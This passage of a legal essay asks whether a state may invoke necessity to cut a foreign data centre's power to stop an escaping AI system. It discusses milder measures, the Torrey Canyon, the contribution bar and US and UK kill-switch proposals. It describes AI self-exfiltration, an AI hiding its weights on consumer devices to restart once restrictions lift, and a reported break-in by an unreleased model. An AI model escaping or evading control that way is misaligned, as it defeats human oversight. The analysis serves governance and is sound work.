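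The experts were more lenient about self-defence. They thought a reasonable mistake about the need for force would excuse a state, because failing to respond to an armed attack can have extremely serious consequences. Oddly, State A might therefore have an excuse for bombing the building on a false alarm, but none for switching it off as a countermeasure on equally good evidence.

States have given the lenient view some support. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking aircraft, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several other governments, including Britain, France and Japan, seemed to agree. Schmitt notes that the International Court of Justice appears to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Oil Platforms*, where it treated necessity as an objective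 requirement.

The legal scholar Marko Milanovic tentatively favours a limited excuse for honest and reasonable mistakes made in on-the-spot defensive reactions. A warship's crew, for example, may have only minutes to decide. But State A would have a weaker claim to that excuse if it had time to ask the provider what the account was for.

Schmitt himself considers the law unsettled, but he thinks a mistake should excuse a state only when the rule it broke requires intent, which the duty to respect sovereignty does not. Otherwise, he argues, State B would bear the loss without any right to reparation, even though State A made the mistake. He expects states to take the same position, especially as autonomous cyber tools become common. A state that gives up some control over an operation has less reason to expect its victims to bear the risk. On this view, if State A used an automatic tool to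 find the AI system and the tool permanently disabled an innocent company's servers, State A would be responsible even if nobody could have foreseen the error.

This strict approach is hard to reconcile with the commentary to Article 25. If a state may rely on evidence reasonably available at the time, good evidence of a danger might be enough even if the danger turns out not to have existed. One way to combine the two is to distinguish a real risk that never led to harm from a risk that never existed. The plea would then cover State A if a dangerous system was present, even one that might have stopped by itself, but not if State A shut down a harmless security test. The Commission did not draw this distinction, so State A could not be sure whether a court would accept it.

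Compensation makes the disagreement less important in practice. Under Article 27, a successful plea of necessity leaves open whether the state must pay for material loss. The commentary explains that, without compensation, a state could shift the cost of protecting itself onto an innocent one, and Hungary accepted in the Danube case that necessity would not free it from compensating its partner. A court could therefore excuse State A's reasonable mistake and still expect it to pay for the damage to the hospital's systems. But the Commission did not specify when a state has to pay, and "material loss" is narrower than the damage a state must make good after a wrongful act.

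## Must the milder measure be tried first?

The surest way for State A to learn whether a suspension works is to try it. If the system stops, the hospital keeps its records and nobody has to estimate the suspension's chance of success. If the system keeps running, State A has proof that the milder measure failed, but it may no longer have time to cut the power.

International law could impose either a duty to consider the suspension or a duty to try it. A duty to consider would require State A to examine the suspension seriously, but State A could reject it on good evidence that it would fail. If the duty were to try, State A would have to let the provider suspend the account, and could do something harsher only after seeing that the system had survived.

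### Considering and trying

Article 25 does not mention trying a milder measure first. Its commentary excludes the plea of necessity if other lawful means are "available", and a measure that would plainly fail is not available in practice. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice pointed to other things Hungary could have done, but it did not hold that a state must try such alternatives and fail before it can plead necessity.

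Yamada's *State of Necessity in International Law* quotes an older, stricter formula from William Pinkney, an American commissioner in the 1797 arbitration over the *Neptune*, whose cargo of food Britain had seized. Citing the jurist Hugo Grotius, Pinkney argued that a state in need may take other people's goods only after it has "tried and found inadequate" all other means of relief. Those means had to be "consistent with the necessity", which presumably excludes any that would take too long.

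In one respect, the 1990 *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration supports a duty to try the milder measure first. French agents had sunk a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand, and under a 1986 agreement two of them had to stay on the Pacific island of Hao. France removed both early and pleaded distress, the defence in Article 24 for saving lives. Among other things, the tribunal required France to show that it had tried in good faith to get New Zealand's consent. Under that approach, State A would have to call State B's government, since a call takes minutes and rarely makes the danger worse.

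These authorities are compatible if State A must always consider the suspension but must try it first only when a failed attempt would leave State A about as able to stop the system as before. No known court decision states the rule this way.

### The *Torrey Canyon*

Lawyers often cite the *Torrey Canyon* as a precedent for the plea of necessity. Britain claimed it bombed the tanker only after all other means had failed, but the record is less clear.

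On 18 March 1967, the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* struck a reef 15 miles west of Land's End, outside British territorial waters, with about 117,000 tons of crude oil on board. Two naval vessels began spraying detergent on the oil that evening, according to *A Brief Chronology of 'Torrey Canyon' Events*, by the Plymouth Laboratory of the Marine Biological Association. After ten days of milder measures, British aircraft bombed the wreck on 28, 29 and 30 March.

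The best of those measures would have been to pump the oil into other ships, but Britain never tried it. According to Hansard (1967), the official record of Parliament, Prime Minister Harold Wilson told the House of Commons on 4 April that the ship's own pumps were out of action and that no tanker that was large enough could safely get close enough. Home Secretary Roy Jenkins added in the debate of 10 April that pumping would have taken many weeks or even months, and that a spark from the equipment could have caused an explosion (Hansard, 1967).

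Britain tried to refloat the ship. A Dutch salvage company and the Navy's chief salvage officer thought they could float it off the reef on the high spring tides, which would peak on 27 and 28 March. An explosion on board killed the captain of the salvage team on 21 March, but the work went on. Ministers had doubts about the plan and decided to take more drastic action if the ship was still on the reef at the end of the spring tides on 28 March. On the evening of 26 March, heavy seas broke the ship's back.

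The government rejected one milder measure on expert advice, tried another that experts thought might work, and decided in advance when to give up. This is good support for a duty to consider every serious option and some support for a duty to try the promising ones, but it doesn't support a duty to try everything. It is also weak evidence of what Britain thought the law required, because the government offered no legal justification and Wilson told the Commons that legal considerations had never inhibited it.

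Another reason to wait was uncertainty about whether bombing would burn the oil. An earlier tanker fire in the Persian Gulf had left about half the oil unburned. Scientists burned oil on an inland lake but failed to ignite a slick at sea. Bombing the ship before it broke up could have released up to 90,000 more tons without burning any of it. Wilson called even the eventual attack "a great gamble". State A would be in a similar position if it did not know whether its crew could stop the generators.

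Most of the oil escaped during the wait before the bombing. The Plymouth Laboratory estimated that about 48,000 tons escaped before the ship broke up and another 40,000 to 50,000 when it did. Roughly 19,000 to 29,000 tons, between a sixth and a quarter of the cargo, could have been left when the bombers arrived. Jenkins told the Commons that the bombing eventually destroyed almost all of the remaining oil, but the laboratory reported that the fires did not last long and some oil went on escaping.

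These figures don't prove that Britain should have bombed sooner, since an early attack might have spilled the same oil. Luck also affected the outcome, because the wind turned and carried most of the oil from the break-up away from England, though a small part eventually reached Brittany.

Sir Keith Joseph, for the opposition, made a better criticism. He accepted that it might have been right to try refloating first, but asked why the government had not prepared to burn the oil at the same time. The first few days were calm and salvors were already on board, so he thought a team could have laid explosive charges, which are more precise than bombs. Asked about this earlier, Wilson had said that the ship was "a floating bomb" and that the work would have been too dangerous. Whoever was right about the charges, State A can try the suspension first at much less risk if a crew is already on its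 way to the switches.

Other states did not object. The United States offered fire trucks and tanker trailers for the relief work, according to a British government letter in The National Archives' *Torrey Canyon oil spill*. Reuters' *Shipping officials from 16 nations meet to draft new tanker laws* (1967) reported that officials from 16 countries met in London on 4 May at Britain's invitation. The 1969 convention on intervention at sea followed. The states' silence is hard to interpret because the bombs fell on a wreck that no one could save, in international waters, and no hospital depended on it. If the bombing had destroyed patients' records in another country, that country's government would probably have protested.

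### When waiting closes the last chance

Britain could look up its deadline in a tide table, but State A can only estimate its own, which is the moment when a second copy can start running elsewhere.

State A's lawyers would rely on the "last window" standard in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which treats a closing opportunity to act as an imminent peril. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* traces this idea to the debate about self-defence before an attack has begun. There, the test is whether a state can reasonably expect that, unless it acts now, it will be unable to defend itself effectively once the attack starts. The same reasoning fits some environmental damage, which becomes irreversible years before anyone sees its full effects. If trying the milder measure would use up the time State A has left, a duty to try it first would leave no time for the harsher measure if the milder one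 failed.

Schaller warns that the standard invites abuse, and that concern is especially strong here because any migrating AI system might copy itself at any moment. A government could therefore claim on any day that this was its last chance to act. Saying that the system "could spread" should not be enough. State A should be able to say what will end its opportunity and roughly when. It could do so, for example, if the provider's traffic records showed a large transfer under way.

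Schmitt, whom Schaller quotes, sees two safeguards in the standard: a very high reasonable expectation of a future attack and a requirement to exhaust other remedies. On that description, the standard affects when State A may act but does not excuse it from using milder measures. State A must still justify its choice of measure separately.

Time pressure is a reason to skip the suspension and cut the power only when State A has time for either measure but not for one after the other, which is rare. When a terabyte of weights is leaving over a one-gigabit line, and the provider needs thirty minutes to suspend the account and ten more to check the result, State A would still have about 93 minutes to cut the power if the suspension failed. Over a ten-gigabit line, the copy would finish before either the provider or a crew that had to drive to the site could stop it.

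### A worked example

A calculation can show when trying the milder measure first is worth the delay. The figures are invented for illustration. They are lower than those used earlier for the same two measures because they allow for generators that keep running and copies outside the building.

Let *c* be the chance that an immediate power cut works, *s* the chance that the suspension works, and *k* the chance that a later power cut works if the suspension has failed. An immediate cut fails with a probability of 1 − *c*. If State A suspends first, it fails only when both the suspension and the later cut fail. Suspending first is therefore no riskier when

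(1 − *s*)(1 − *k*) ≤ 1 − *c*.

The table compares three cases, all with *c* = 0.8.

| Case | *s* | *k* | Failed suspensions that State A notices | Risk of failure if it cuts power at once | Risk of failure if it suspends first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working controls | 0.7 | 0.6 | All | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Compromised controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | All | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Poor monitoring | 0.7 | 0.6 | Half | 0.20 | 0.21 |

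If the controls work, State A is safer trying the suspension first, even though it succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the cut 80 per cent, because State A can still make the cut if the suspension fails. The immediate cut is then neither the only way to stop the system nor the best one. Trying the suspension first also means that the hospital loses power in 30 per cent of cases instead of all of them. State A's lawyers could not reject the suspension merely by proving that it works less often.

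If the system has probably taken over the provider's software, trying the suspension first doubles the risk of failure, so State A has a good argument that it did not have to try it. State A would need evidence for the low figures, such as earlier commands that had no effect. Even with that evidence, State A would have answered only the objection that a milder measure was available. Article 25 would still rule out a cut that seriously impaired an essential interest of State B.

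**Poor monitoring.** State A makes the later cut only if it knows that the suspension has failed. If it misses half of the failures, the risk rises from 0.12 to 0.21 (0.3 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5)), which is one percentage point higher than the risk of cutting at once. Under Arimatsu and Schmitt's condition that the chances be roughly equal, State A should probably still suspend first, given what the hospital stands to lose. The two plans would be about equally risky if State A noticed 56 per cent of failures, and it might manage that by checking whether the chips still draw power.

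The same formula gives the lowest success rate at which the suspension is worth trying. If *k* is 0.6, the suspension needs only a 50 per cent chance of working. If waiting did not weaken the later cut, *k* would also be 0.8, and even a suspension with little chance of success would add no risk. If waiting made the cut useless, the suspension would have to be as reliable as an immediate cut. Much of the disagreement about how effective a milder measure must be is therefore about *k*, which State A can raise by sending a crew to the site before the provider starts.

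The calculation leaves out harm the system does during the delay. If patients in State A could die within the half hour, a better chance of eventual success may not justify waiting. A failed suspension could also lead the system to copy itself faster, which would lower *k*. State A can't measure any of these chances precisely, so its officials would do better to test whether their decision would stay the same under reasonable changes in the figures than to defend a single number.

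### Step by step, or automatically?

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different responses to two kinds of AI emergency. In an adversarial incident, where an AI system intentionally undermines human control, authorities respond with deliberate steps of increasing severity. In an accidental incident, control fails for structural reasons, such as several systems interacting too fast for people to supervise. Automatic cut-offs called circuit-breakers then separate the systems until people can investigate. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have automatic emergency shutdowns.

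He divides both kinds of response into three classes.

| Class | Steps against a hostile system | Automatic cut-offs for an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI built to counter the rogue one | Kill switches, confined test environments, points at which a person must approve an action |
| 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, coordinated international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on computing power |
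| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure, including power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, disconnecting infrastructure across borders |

The classes are a poor guide to necessity. Class 0 covers measures up to and including the disruption of a single data centre, so it doesn't distinguish the suspension from a cut confined to the building in State B, which is the difference that matters most to the hospital. The class also depends on the incident's severity, which is closer to a test of proportionality. A very severe incident could justify a Class 2 response in this scheme, but State A would still have to explain why a Class 0 measure would not have ended it.

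The running example comes close to what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has escaped but has not yet set up backup copies. A narrow measure has the best chance of working during this period. But State A may not know then whether it faces a hostile system or a faulty program that copies files, so it may not know which of the two methods applies.

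An automatic cut-off doesn't try a milder measure first, because somebody has already compared the measures and chosen a trigger. If the trigger suspends one account, a false alarm does limited damage and the provider can reverse it. If it cuts power to a district, it may do so without anyone checking what the local hospital is doing that day. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic cut-offs are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much harm. He would reserve such measures for the top of the ladder, with very reliable verification and the highest political approval, although he doubts that anyone could get that verification quickly.

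His framework is a proposal without test results, and it does not cover international law. He says that containment may require either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty. The framework is useful evidence of how planners think, but a court could not use it to decide whether State A was entitled to skip a step.

### Does the need for speed earn a state more latitude?

Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, discusses a legal version of the same problem. A victim of a cyber operation may have only seconds to respond, and so may need software that chooses its actions without human approval. Such software can misjudge unfamiliar situations, reproduce errors in its data and act for reasons nobody can reconstruct. But a very strict proportionality test would favor whoever attacks first.

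His solution is a bargain. In self-defence and countermeasures, the state gets a margin of appreciation if it has taken all feasible precautions to limit the harm. He lists four kinds:

- mapping the opponent's network
- having more than one system, so that another can watch the first
- helping to repair damage, including in third countries
- regularly reviewing how the software performs.

Because time is short, some precautions can come before the incident and others after the response.

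Margulies presents the duty to take precautions in these two fields as law that is still developing. In his view, existing law already gives precautions value as evidence, so a state that can prove it took care will more easily persuade others that any excess harm was minor. He does not discuss the plea of necessity, whose "only way" condition leaves less room for deference.

If State A's automatic tool suspends the account and a second program checks that the hospital's servers are still running, State A can show that it considered the hospital even though no official had time to. Later repairs would help State A's case less, because it can help restore a database the next day but can't undo a death during the outage. A good repair also doesn't show that cutting off the site was necessary.

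The more harmful measure is also the slower one, because a crew has to reach the generators. A lack of time therefore explains why State A did not consult State B much better than it explains why State A chose that measure.

### Several measures at once

State A does not have to finish one measure before starting another. During the *Torrey Canyon* operation, ships sprayed detergent while the salvors worked on the tanker. Similarly, a crew can go to the power supply while the provider suspends the account. Sending the crew does not harm the hospital, and if State B has agreed to the crew's presence, State A does not need to plead necessity for it.

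Cutting the power at the same moment as the suspension leaves a 6 per cent risk of failure (0.3 × 0.2), using the working-controls figures and assuming the two measures fail for unrelated reasons. Suspending first leaves a 12 per cent risk. State A can truthfully argue that the combination is safer, but the hospital would lose power every time, including in the 70 per cent of cases in which the suspension alone would have worked.

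If any improvement in the odds were enough to justify a measure, State A could always justify taking every measure at once, and the necessity requirement would not constrain it. State A would have to explain why it needed the extra safety before the provider reported back, and why preparing the cut without making it was not enough.

### Staging a cut to spare the hospital

If the suspension fails, State A does not have to go straight to blacking out the whole building. It can stop all jobs that use accelerators, then disconnect the machines that hold those chips, and cut power to the rest only if the system survives. If the building has separate circuits, the hospital's servers can stay on throughout. A short warning would let hospital staff print the most urgent records and close their databases properly.

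The plea covers only what is strictly necessary, so a state with good reason to cut some of the power may still be responsible for cutting the rest. If the building has only one supply and nobody can separate the circuits in time, cutting the power in stages is not a real alternative.

Britain took precautions of this kind before it bombed the tanker. Almost 44 hours passed between the break-up and the first attack on the wreck. According to Hansard, the authorities first had to tow a lightship away and warn shipping, and many small ships listened for warnings only at nine in the morning. Aircraft tried to ignite a slick an hour after that morning's nine o'clock warning, and bombed the wreck at the next low tide. Jenkins argued that every hour of the delay had been necessary and that little more oil had escaped during it. State A may have only minutes, but it would need very few of them to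 phone the hospital.

Staging also has risks, because each step takes time and a system that can read the hospital's messages may learn what is coming. State A could keep the warning short and give it by telephone. It could also skip a stage it does not have time to complete, for the same reason that it could skip a hopeless suspension.

### When the need ends

A lawful cut can become unlawful if it lasts too long. Article 27 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) preserves the duty to comply with the original obligation "if and to the extent that" the justification no longer exists. The words "to the extent" mean that once State A no longer needs to keep the hospital's servers off, it has to let them restart, even if it can still justify isolating the accelerators in the same building.

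In the *Rainbow Warrior* case, a majority of the tribunal accepted that a medical emergency had justified France in removing one agent, Major Mafart, from Hao, but France breached its obligations by failing to send him back once the emergency was over. In the *Caroline* correspondence, Lord Ashburton likewise accepted that necessity could suspend another state's rights only for the shortest possible period.

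Gruetzemacher's rule for hostile systems supports the opposite conclusion. Authorities should keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it too early puts them back where they started. He describes how a system might hide pieces of its weights on consumers' devices, together with a program that monitors the news and restarts the system when the restrictions end. He writes that the only sure way to prevent this is to leave some or all of the measures in place indefinitely.

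Applied to a blackout, that rule could keep a hospital offline for weeks while investigators looked for a copy that might not exist. State A must maintain some measure that contains the threat, but it need not be the measure it started with. Once technicians have removed the system's disks and disconnected its machines, a continued suspension can replace the power cut. A suspected copy in State C does not justify prolonging the blackout in State B.

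The case is harder if the building's other servers might hold a hidden copy. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode" that allows diagnosis before they return to normal operation. The hospital's servers could come back online first, connected only to the hospital through a monitored line. To object even to that, State A would need evidence about those particular servers. Under the commentary, a state may rely on the evidence reasonably available at the time. For a measure that lasts several days, this presumably means the evidence available on each day.

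## Does a state that prepared no milder measure lose its justification?

So far, the provider in State B has been able to suspend a single account. Suppose instead that it has no tool for stopping one customer's jobs, the building has a single electrical supply, and State A's cyber agency has only ever practised switching off whole sites. State B does not answer, and the system will finish copying itself within the hour. Switching off the whole site may then be the only way to protect State A's hospitals, but only because nobody arranged for anything milder.

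### The contribution bar

Under Article 25(2)(b), a state may not plead necessity if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity". The International Law Commission's commentary adds that the contribution must be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". The Commission made this rule stricter than the one for distress because it wanted to keep necessity within narrower limits. A state loses the plea of distress only if the emergency is due to its own conduct, alone or together with other causes.

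A state's failure to act can count as contributing to an emergency. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had helped to bring about its emergency "by act or omission". The CMS tribunal found that Argentina had contributed substantially to its own crisis, but the LG&E tribunal found that it had not.

Article 25 does not specify whether the state must have been at fault, and two tribunals disagreed on this in claims over the same water company near Buenos Aires. In *Impregilo* (2011), the tribunal accepted that well-meant but badly designed policies could bar the plea. In *Urbaser* (2016), the tribunal required that the government had intended the crisis or had known that its policies would lead to one. Suppose State A kept its AI rules light to attract investment, and a laboratory there then lost control of the system. State A might lose the plea under *Impregilo*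 but would probably keep it under *Urbaser*.

### Does a failure to regulate count?

State B's best argument is that Article 25 refers to a contribution to the "situation of necessity", which is broader than the peril. A state is in that situation only if it faces a grave danger and has no other way to avert it. State A may have contributed to the lack of alternatives, for example by never giving its agency a way to stop a single workload, even if it had nothing to do with the system's escape.

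It would also be unfair to let a state save money by not preparing a narrow measure when patients in another country may later suffer the harm. If State A could still plead necessity, it would have little reason to prepare. State A cannot answer merely that no treaty obliged it to pass an AI law, because Article 25 does not require a state's contribution to the situation of necessity to be unlawful.

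State A can reply that its failure to pass a law is too remote from the blackout. The decisions of a laboratory, a cloud company and perhaps a thief came in between, and the law might not have changed the result. Suppose, for illustration, that a law requiring providers to have a tool for suspending single customers had a 50 per cent chance of covering this provider, and that the tool had an 80 per cent chance of working. The law would then have had a 40 per cent chance of preventing the blackout, so the blackout was more likely than not to happen anyway. State A's laws may not even apply to a foreign company's building in State B.

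A broad reading would also make the plea nearly useless. After any disaster, someone can name a law that would have helped.

The WannaCry malware of May 2017 shows how states' contributions to a danger can differ. It spread with an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and lost, and it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. The infected computers lacked a security update that Microsoft had released two months earlier. Neither the United States nor Britain pleaded necessity. If they had, the American role in making and losing the tool would have looked like a substantial contribution. Britain's failure to update hospital computers made the harm worse, but Britain could have argued that this was incidental to an attack that spread around the world.

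The same distinction applies to a migrating AI system. If State A's own agency released it, the plea should fail. The plea is also likely to fail if a regulator in State A knew that a laboratory's agents could access their own weights, had the power to order a repair, and did nothing. A general failure to pass AI legislation is much weaker evidence of a substantial contribution. A government that ignored clear warnings falls between these cases, and no known court decision on the plea settles whether that is enough to defeat it.

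### The host state's failure

The bar applies only to the state that pleads necessity. If State B never required its cloud companies to be able to suspend single customers, that failure does not prevent State A from pleading necessity. State A's case is even stronger if it had asked State B for such controls and State B had refused.

State B's failure may reduce what State A has to pay. Under Article 39, a court setting reparation for a wrongful act must consider any wilful or negligent contribution to the damage by the injured state, or by a person or entity for whom it claims. State A could point to the missing controls, or to a hospital that kept no second copy of its records. Article 39 does not directly cover compensation after a successful plea, but a court could reason similarly. It would be harder to reduce the claim of a patient who had no part in either decision.

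State B's lack of preparation does not by itself prove a breach of due diligence. It also does not remove the protection for State B's essential interests, such as its hospital system, however careless its government has been.

Often both states will have failed. If the system escaped from a laboratory that State A had neglected to supervise, and the provider in State B then had no way to isolate it, State A can't use State B's failure to excuse its own. State A may still decide to cut the power to save lives, but it would owe full reparation for a breach. Even without the plea, it would have some reason to limit the harm, because it would pay less if it caused less damage.

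### Tools on the day and tools a careful state would have had

Instead of relying on the contribution bar, State B could argue that a milder measure should count as "available" because a careful state would have had one. This argument would be powerful because any lawful alternative defeats the plea, whereas a contribution does so only if it is substantial.

Reading "available" to include every tool that a careful state would have bought does not fit Article 25 well, because even a small lapse in preparation would then defeat the plea, and the threshold for contribution would have little purpose. The better reading is that "available" refers to what State A could use before the danger became unavoidable, and that the contribution bar deals with earlier neglect. State A must still consider tools it could make in time. If its engineers have an hour and could write a program in forty minutes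 that stops the right jobs, that program is available.

In the law of armed conflict, what is "feasible" also depends mainly on the circumstances at the time, as Britain and several other states said when they joined Additional Protocol I. State A's cyber unit would therefore not breach the duty to take precautions merely because it had never developed a way to disable individual servers.

Human rights law also considers what the state did before it used force. In *Güleç v. Turkey* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights considered the death of a schoolboy during a demonstration at which gendarmes fired a machine gun from an armoured vehicle. The gendarmes apparently had no truncheons, shields, water cannon, rubber bullets or tear gas. The Court called this lack of equipment "incomprehensible and unacceptable", because the region was under a state of emergency and the authorities could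 have expected disorder. It held that Turkey had violated the right to life. In 1990, a United Nations congress adopted principles on the use of force that similarly ask governments to equip police with a range of means, so that officers can vary the force they use.

A patient's family could use the same reasoning if a blackout killed the patient and the government had expected such an emergency but prepared no other response. The comparison is imperfect because every police force knows about shields and tear gas, whereas hardly anyone has had to remove an AI system from a shared building. The gendarmes also shot directly into a crowd, while a power cut harms patients indirectly. The family's argument would become stronger as narrow shutdown tools became ordinary equipment. It is also easier to make against State B, which governs both the building and the hospital, than against a state acting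 from abroad.

### What lawmakers have proposed

Proposals in Washington and London suggest what tools governments may soon expect companies to have. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

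In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in May. He worked on it with a campaign group, as ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* explains, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. MPs grouped the clause with others for debate on 16 June, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records.

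The table compares the sponsor's 13 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with Sobel's clause in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026).

| | US bill | UK new clause 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prepare | Companies that sell access to an AI system that cost over $100 million in computing to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year | Operators of data centres that train, deploy or run AI |
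| Narrowest shutdown | One account, user or pattern of use | One AI system |
| Widest shutdown | The whole AI system | The whole data centre |
| When the government may order it | After deciding that a covered incident has occurred, such as a system gaining access to its own weights without permission | On reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has helped to compromise important networks and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
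| Limit on the order | Action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident | No express test of proportionality or of milder means |
| Later control | Report to Congress, and review by a federal appeals court | Report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court may order compensation if officials step in to enforce the rules |

The draft US bill describes measures ranging from slowing a system down to disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it and shutting it down. It also mentions moving services that depend on the system to a backup. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), developers would have to maintain the ability to throttle a system. Under the draft, however, the Secretary of Homeland Security only has to consider requiring the full range when making the rules. The Secretary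 must require the ability to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

The draft requires an emergency order to be proportionate to the incident, but not to be the mildest order that would work. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the draft does not repeat this duty for emergency orders. A company that defied such an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

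The bill would help less with a migrating AI system than its name suggests. It covers companies that operate an AI system and sell access to it, so it appears not to cover a firm that only rents out chips. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face break-in began during such a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to that break-in, although the draft is dated eight days before OpenAI disclosed it. A more substantial objection in the article comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and he fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. If he is right, a state could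 pass such a law and still have no milder measure ready when it needed one.

Sobel's British clause would require data centre operators to install shutdown equipment, keep secure lines to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. That could make a shutdown much faster. But it would not require operators to be able to keep a hospital's servers running while removing an AI system from the same building. After a shutdown, the data centre could not resume operations until it had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Unless the regulations allowed a partial restart, the hospital might stay offline after the shutdown was no longer needed.

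The definition of an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre is also awkward to apply to a migrating AI system. It covers systems made available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A system running secretly on a stolen account is not made available to customers, so the clause might apply only if the system were a copy of a product already on offer.

In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to create emergency powers, including the power to shut down data centres. He called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government rejected the amendment. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by a software company executive, the government replied that Britain can't simply turn AI off,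 and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

The reply is right about copies abroad, but it doesn't explain why Britain shouldn't be able to stop a copy in a British data centre, which might be the only copy. The reply could also count against Britain later, because a government that had considered and rejected an emergency power could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the need for one. It could still argue that the power would have made no difference.

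The government has since taken some steps. On 12 October it announced that it would explore stronger protection for hospitals and utilities against loss of control, and that officials were studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). It tabled its own amendment a week later. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article by Smith (2026), describes broad powers to inspect AI companies, test their products and penalise those that refuse. These powers would let the government learn about a system before an emergency, but Smith does not describe a power to shut one down. By late October, the bill had reached its last substantive stage for amendments.

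For State A, the US bill is the more useful evidence, because its drafters thought large AI companies could be ready to suspend a single account. A court might cite it to show that such a tool was practicable in 2026. But it would be much weaker evidence that the provider in State B had the tool, or that State A was careless not to require it, since Congress had not required it either.

### Why these proposals do not bind states

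If enacted, both proposals would be domestic law, binding companies and officials under American and British jurisdiction. They would not show that either government believed international law required it to prepare milder measures, because a legislature can require kill switches simply to make its own country safer.

Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law, national legislation counts as practice, but the practice must be widespread, representative and consistent. Two countries' proposals fall far short of that standard. States must also act out of a sense of legal right or obligation, and the Commission would look for evidence of this in public statements, diplomatic correspondence, government legal opinions and national court decisions.

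A customary rule requiring preparation would need its own evidence, because a state can accept that it must use a milder measure it has without accepting that it must acquire one. Many governments, including those that host most of the world's data centres, would have to require narrow shutdown tools and say that they owed this to other states. Protests would also help establish the rule. Suppose State B complained that State A had caused a blackout after neglecting to prepare anything else, and other governments supported the complaint. If State A answered that it had prepared as well as it could, it would be accepting the rule and disputing only the facts. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Nicaragua v. United States*, holding that a state that defends its conduct by invoking an exception to a rule tends to confirm the rule. If State A answered that it owed other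 states no preparation, and most governments agreed, there would be no such customary rule.
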